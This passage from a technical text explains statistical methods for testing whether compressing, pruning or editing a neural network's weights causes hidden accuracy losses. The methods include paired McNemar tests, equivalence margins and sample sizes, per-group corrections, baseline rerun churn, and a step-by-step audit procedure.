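| Net accuracy change | Correct answers | Overall gain or loss | New errors offset by repairs |
| New errors | Correct answers for each item | Right answers lost | Shrinking margins; changes between wrong answers |
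| Churn | Correct answers for each item | Changes in correctness, either way | Whether changes help; changes between wrong answers |
| Decision change rate | Nothing further | Every changed top answer | Whether changes help; shrinking margins |
| KL divergence | Probabilities | Shifts before an answer changes, especially answers that become very improbable | Whether shifts help; differences between texts in how many decisions a given KL implies |
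| Total variation | Probabilities | Share of probability moved; roughly how many tokens change after rounding or pruning | Whether shifts help; whether the order of answers changed |
| Change per group, largest loss | Correct answers, group labels, enough items per group | Where losses fall | Groups absent from the test; differences within a group |
| Worst-group accuracy | Correct answers, group labels, enough items per group | The worst-served group after the change | Large losses in groups that started well |
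| Low percentile across groups | Correct answers and many groups | Poor accuracy shared by several groups | Failures in fewer groups than the percentile covers |

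## Designing a test for off-target damage

In the example of 1,000 test items, a weight change caused 90 new errors and 85 repairs, so accuracy fell from 80% to 79.5%. Those items are a sample of the inputs the network will receive, and another sample could easily have shown 85 new errors and 90 repairs. The tester therefore has to work out whether the change lowers accuracy in general, and how large a loss is consistent with the results.

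### McNemar's paired test

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the items whose correctness changed. If the weight change doesn't affect accuracy in general, each of these items is as likely to be a repair as a new error, like the toss of a fair coin. With $b$ new errors and $r$ repairs, the test computes

$$z=\frac{b-r}{\sqrt{b+r}},$$

which approximately follows a standard normal distribution if accuracy hasn't changed. In the example, $z$ is 5/√175, or 0.38. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 71% of the time, so the p-value is 0.71. Testers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

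Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from different test items is much less sensitive. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that this mistake makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is when accuracy is near 50% and churn is 10%.

The test also distinguishes between changes with similar churn. Kübler and colleagues tested two modified versions of Llama 3.1 on about 25,000 items. The first had 8-bit weights and activations. The second kept its original weights but stored some intermediate values in 8 bits. Churn was 8.7% in the first and 9.0% in the second, but accuracy rose by 0.04 points in the first (one-sided p = 0.60) and fell by 0.79 points in the second (one-sided p = 0.00002).

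When few items change, the normal approximation is poor, and a tester can instead add up the exact coin-toss probabilities. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found this exact version too cautious. In their scenarios with up to 100 items and no real difference, it gave a false alarm 2% of the time on average instead of 5%. They recommend a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in 9,595 scenarios.

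### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

A p-value of 0.71 doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same. With ten items, a loss is significant on the exact test only if there are at least six new errors, so the test would almost always miss a fall of a few points. Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no change is common in other fields too. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all relied on a non-significant result.

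To show that a change is negligible, a tester first has to declare how large a difference would matter. This is the equivalence margin. The standard procedure then runs two one-sided tests. One tries to rule out a fall as large as the margin, and the other tries to rule out a rise as large as the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester can call the networks equivalent within that margin. This gives the same verdict as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. For paired results from $n$ items, the interval is approximately

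$$\text{net change}\pm1.645\sqrt{\frac{\text{churn}-(\text{net change})^2}{n}}.$$

McNemar's test and the equivalence test can each succeed or fail, so there are four possible outcomes. The table uses a margin of 2 points.

| Items | New errors | Repairs | Net change (points) | McNemar p-value | 90% interval (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | 85 | −0.5 | 0.71 | −2.7 to +1.7 | undecided |
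| 10,000 | 900 | 850 | −0.5 | 0.23 | −1.2 to +0.2 | equivalent |
| 100,000 | 9,000 | 8,500 | −0.5 | 0.0002 | −0.7 to −0.3 | worse, but equivalent within the margin |
| 1,000 | 140 | 85 | −5.5 | 0.0002 | −8.0 to −3.0 | worse |

The first three rows have the same net change and churn. With 1,000 items, the true loss could be more than 2 points, while 100,000 items are enough to establish that there is a loss and that it is small.

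### How many items a test needs

The required number of items depends on the churn and the margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses the formula

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times\text{churn}}{(\text{equivalence margin})^2}.$$

The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.842 is meant to give an 80% chance of passing when the two networks are equally accurate. With 12% churn and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives about 1,855 items.

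The two-sided claim needs more than 1,855 items. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Lakens and Shieh, 2016) replaces 0.842 with 1.282 when the true difference is zero, because a chance difference in either direction can make the test fail. With 1,855 items, the chance of passing is only about 60%. Raising it to 80% takes about 2,570 items. Singh's formula is right for a tester who wants to rule out only a fall in accuracy.

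| Equivalence margin | Items to rule out a fall | Items to rule out a fall and a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,420 | 10,277 |
| 2 points | 1,855 | 2,570 |
| 3 points | 825 | 1,142 |

These figures apply when the weight change has no effect on accuracy. If it lowers accuracy by 1 point and the margin is 2 points, the drop is only 1 point below the margin, and the tester needs about 7,420 items.

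A harder test can need fewer items. Singh found typical churn of 14% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 4.8% on GPQA, a set of much harder science questions, so MMLU needs almost three times as many items for the same margin.

### What published comparisons can support

In August 2026, Singh collected published item-by-item results for 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed language model and its original on one task. The models had from 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. The median churn was 12%, and the median change in accuracy, up or down, was 2.2 points.

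In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but individual results still changed in 128 of those 145. The median churn across the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a compressed model with 7 billion weights made 34 new errors on 198 geography questions and corrected 34 of the original model's errors.

Most of the comparisons couldn't settle whether compression had done any harm:

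| | Community versions of 2023 models | Newer versions from one vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significant difference | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

(The last three rows add up to slightly more than 100% because a few comparisons were both equivalent and significantly different.) The newer versions changed about a third as many results, but the tests often had too few items to show that even this smaller change was negligible. The collection covers what people chose to publish, so it doesn't show how compression behaves in general.

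Singh also audited 16 claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation that a compressed model matches its original. None had an equivalence margin set in advance. Ten used words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a result measured afterwards. Three of the sources released item-by-item results for other tasks, but none released them for the tasks its claim was about, so outsiders could not run a paired test.

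Five of the 16 reported too little to assess numerically. Singh checked the other 11 against a 2-point margin, using churn from similar models in the collection, and found that ten had tested enough items. The exception was the paper that introduced the rounding method GPTQ, which tested 1,838 items but needed 2,010. Singh considers this result uncertain because slightly lower churn would reverse it. With the corrected formula, the paper would need about 2,780 items, and the requirement stays above 1,838 across the middle half of the churn estimates. The other ten still have enough items. Having enough items only makes an equivalence test worth running, and Singh doesn't call any of the claims false.

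A network can pass a strict equivalence test and still make many new errors. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) compared the original Clef model with a 4-bit version on 31,275 questions. Clef has 27 billion weights and chooses among fixed options. The net loss was six questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to +0.16 percentage points. The two versions were therefore equivalent within a quarter of a point, yet 436 answers got worse. Testers have to measure each group separately to find out whether such errors fall mostly on one group.

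### Finding one damaged class among 100

Suppose a test has 100 classes with 100 items each, and a weight change lowers average accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. If the change corrects no existing errors, it introduces 50 new ones.

If all 50 are in one class, the exact McNemar p-value for that class is $2\times0.5^{50}$, or about 2 in a million billion. But the tester has run 100 tests, so at the 5% level up to five undamaged classes could give false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each class then needs a p-value below 0.0005 to count as damaged, and the damaged class's p-value is still far below that.

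If the new errors are spread evenly, 50 classes have one each. A single changed item gives a p-value of 1, so no class test can reach significance. To be significant after the correction, a class with no repairs needs at least 12 new errors. Repairs raise this minimum, to 25 for a class with five repairs.

The tester should also run McNemar's test on all 10,000 items together. It detects the loss in both cases but doesn't distinguish between them. If 50 repairs in other classes cancelled the 50 new errors, the overall test would detect no loss, while the test of the damaged class would give the same result as before.

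Proving that no class lost much accuracy takes more data. With 12% churn, a class with 100 items has roughly an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. For an 80% chance that all 100 classes pass, each would need about 265 items. The claim that every class is equivalent doesn't require a Bonferroni correction, because every class must pass for the claim to hold.

### Testing many groups

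The Bonferroni correction can miss moderate damage to many groups. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $0.05k/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. It then flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

Suppose 20 of the 100 classes each have eight new errors and no repairs, which gives each a p-value of 0.0078. Bonferroni requires 0.0005 and flags none of them. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the 20th-smallest p-value with 0.05 × 20/100 = 0.01 and flags all 20. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes an empirical likelihood method for the same purpose in fairness audits, which limits the expected share of wrongly flagged groups in large samples.

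Ginjala and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction in their tests of pruned speech recognition. Word error rate rose by 0.43 points for Asian speakers (adjusted p = 0.006) and 0.38 points for Hispanic speakers (adjusted p = 0.15). The increases were nearly equal, but only the first was statistically significant. These results don't show that pruning harmed one group and spared the other. A report should give a confidence interval for every group, including those without a significant result.

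Kübler and colleagues suggest another test for damage that may affect only one of several tasks. They compute McNemar's $z$ for each task and keep the largest. To account for having picked the worst task, they simulate fair coin tosses for the changed items in every task, record the largest $z$ each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the observed one.

For a version of Llama 3.1 with 8-bit weights, the test on all items together gave a p-value of 0.21, while the test of the worst task gave 0.014. Some tasks may therefore have lost accuracy even though the average fell by only 0.11 points. This evidence is weak because the researchers applied several tests to each of ten versions of the model.

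### Confirming the worst group and searching for others

The largest loss measured in any group may be due to chance, so the tester has to confirm it on fresh items from that group. Suppose the weight change causes an average of five new errors and five repairs in each of 100 classes, purely at random. No class has really lost accuracy, but the worst one will appear to lose about 8 points. On 100 fresh items from that class, the expected loss is zero.

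A tester can guard against this by splitting the items in two, finding the worst group in one half and testing it again in the other. The second test involves only one group, so it doesn't need a correction. Five new errors without any repairs are then enough for a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

The same split lets a tester search for groups that nobody named in advance. In the first half, the tester can group items by combinations of recorded attributes, by the original network's confidence, or by the similarity of their feature vectors. A small decision tree that predicts which items became new errors may also suggest a description of an affected group, such as dark photos of older men. Any pattern found this way is a hypothesis until the tester confirms it on the second half.

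In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), Cherian and Candès point out that similar results for a few groups don't rule out large gaps among smaller ones. But a tester who checks enough groups will probably find some gap. Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test items at random, to calculate limits that hold for many groups at once, so a tester can search for the worst group and its limit will still be valid. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) stresses that results for very small groups remain uncertain under any method.

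### Rerunning the unchanged network

Some answers change even when the weights don't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions affects the total, and that order can depend on the software, the hardware and how the system groups requests. Kübler and colleagues measured the effect on Llama 3.1:

| Change | Churn |
|---|---|
| Same command run again | 1.3% |
| One processor instead of eight | 2.4% |
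| Different hardware | 2.7% |
| Different software | 2.8% |
| 8-bit weights | 4.5% |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% |

A comparison that changed both the weights and the software could therefore blame compression for churn that the software caused.

Decisions can change when a model is rerun with the same weights, and the number of changes varies between systems, so testers have to measure this baseline on their own system. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that rounding the smaller of two Clef models to 8 bits in one format changed 21 of 2,400 decisions, while restarting a 4-bit version of the same model with identical weights and settings changed 20. When the uncompressed model ran on other server software, restarting it changed none. Khan and Tiwari also found no changes among 2,294 decisions when they reran Laya with different batch sizes or a different order of items. Reporting the baseline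 next to the number of changes after a weight change is better than subtracting it, because some items may change in both comparisons.

The scoring rule has to stay fixed too. When Singh changed only the rule that extracts a final answer from a small Qwen model's text, the model's measured accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Repeating random changes

The damage from one random draw of noise or faults is a poor predictor of the damage from the next. After each draw, the tester should compute accuracy for every group and record the lowest, then report a percentile of these values across draws. Averaging each group's accuracy across draws before taking the lowest can hide the damage. If every draw ruined one random class out of 100, each class would lose only about 1% of its accuracy on average, even though every draw reduced one class's accuracy to zero.

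After testing 59 independent random weight changes, a tester can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all such changes are worse than the worst one tested. For changes that an attacker chooses, the tester needs the searches and certified bounds described earlier.

Compression can involve random draws as well. GPTQ and AWQ, another rounding method, use sample texts to decide how to round the weights. Singh drew five sets of texts, ran both methods on each set, and compared their accuracy on eight combinations of model and task. In five of the eight, GPTQ was more accurate with some sets and AWQ with others. Anyone who compared the methods using only one set could easily have misjudged which was more accurate.

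### Choosing items close to the target

When a weight change is aimed at particular inputs, testing similar inputs is a more efficient way to find side effects than testing random ones. Suppose the change affects 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs but 1 in 50 of those that resemble the target. A test would then need about 150 similar inputs to have a 95% chance of including an affected one, compared with about 30,000 random inputs.

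For a change to the last layer, the tester can calculate how much the change narrows each input's decision margin and choose the inputs that lose the largest share of their margin. For changes to earlier layers, the tester can choose inputs whose feature vectors are similar to those of the targeted inputs, though this is a rougher guide. Tests of edited facts should include other questions about the same subject.

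The test still needs random items, because a weight change can also affect inputs that look nothing like the target. Results for the random items should be kept separate from results for items similar to the target, since the similar items don't represent ordinary use.

A test also needs a separate set of unfamiliar inputs, because weight changes can alter more decisions on them. Storing Laya's weights in a 16-bit format changed 0.2% of its decisions on items like its training data and 2.2% on public benchmark questions. Removing six layers changed 0.9% of decisions on the familiar items and 9.1% on the benchmark questions.

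### Measuring both errors for each person

In face verification, the tester should set the match threshold using the unchanged network and people who don't appear in the test. The tester should then keep that threshold for the changed network, because a new one could hide the damage.

The tester should then compute a false non-match rate and a false match rate for each person. The mismatched pairs should include pairs with anyone the change targeted. To show with 95% confidence that one person's false match rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 independent comparisons with no false matches. The tester should compute confidence intervals by resampling people instead of pairs, because one unusual face can affect many pairs.

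### A test procedure

1. Write down the target inputs, the groups to test and the equivalence margins before running anything. Use the expected churn to work out how many items the test needs.
2. Collect random items from real use, extra items for small groups, and items similar to any targets. Split them into a search half and a confirmation half, keeping all items from one person in the same half.
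3. Fix the software, hardware, batch size, scoring rule and any match threshold. Run the unchanged network twice to measure the baseline churn.
4. Run the changed network under the same conditions and save the answer and probabilities for every item. Repeat this for each draw if the change is random.
5. Search the first half for damaged groups that the plan didn't name, and decide which ones to test again.
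6. Test the overall change and the groups named in step 1 on all the items, correcting for the number of groups. Test the newly found groups only on the confirmation half, correcting for their number if there are several.
7. Report new errors, repairs, churn and baseline churn, with a confidence interval for the net change overall and in each group. Compare each interval with its margin.
8. Release the item-by-item results, as Singh recommends, so that others can repeat the tests and try different groups.

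This procedure can't detect damage that affects only people or kinds of input missing from the test. It will probably miss a change that affects only a handful of inputs, because even a test in which no answer changes is consistent with up to about $3/n$ of all answers having changed. It can also miss substantial losses in small groups. In the 100-class example, a class could lose 11 correct answers on its 100 items without a significant result on the corrected test. The results apply only to the weights that the tester ran, so a later fault, edit or round of compression requires a new test.
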